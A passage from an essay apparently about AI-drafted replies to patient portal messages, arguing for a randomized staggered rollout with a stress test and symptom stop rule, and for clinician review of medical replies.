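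Introducing the prompts in a random order would resolve much of this disagreement. UC San Diego did this with its physicians, and the only drawback was a three-week delay for half of them. With 10,000 patients, 5,000 could start now and 5,000 in six months. By the trial-size formula used earlier, two groups of that size could detect an SMD of about 0.06, half the 0.12 that GPT-4's lead in ratings might translate into. The prompts would still need a stress test first, and a rule that stops them when a patient reports symptoms.

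Replies to medical questions carry more risk, so the case for sending them without anyone reading them first is much weaker. Tim Burdick, a family physician and coauthor of the Dartmouth paper, doesn't foresee portals answering patients without a clinician editing the reply first. Drafts that a clinician reviews are easier to defend, but the better reasons for a hospital to introduce them are the kinder replies and lighter mental load that the pilots reported. The published studies give it little reason to budget for saved hours.
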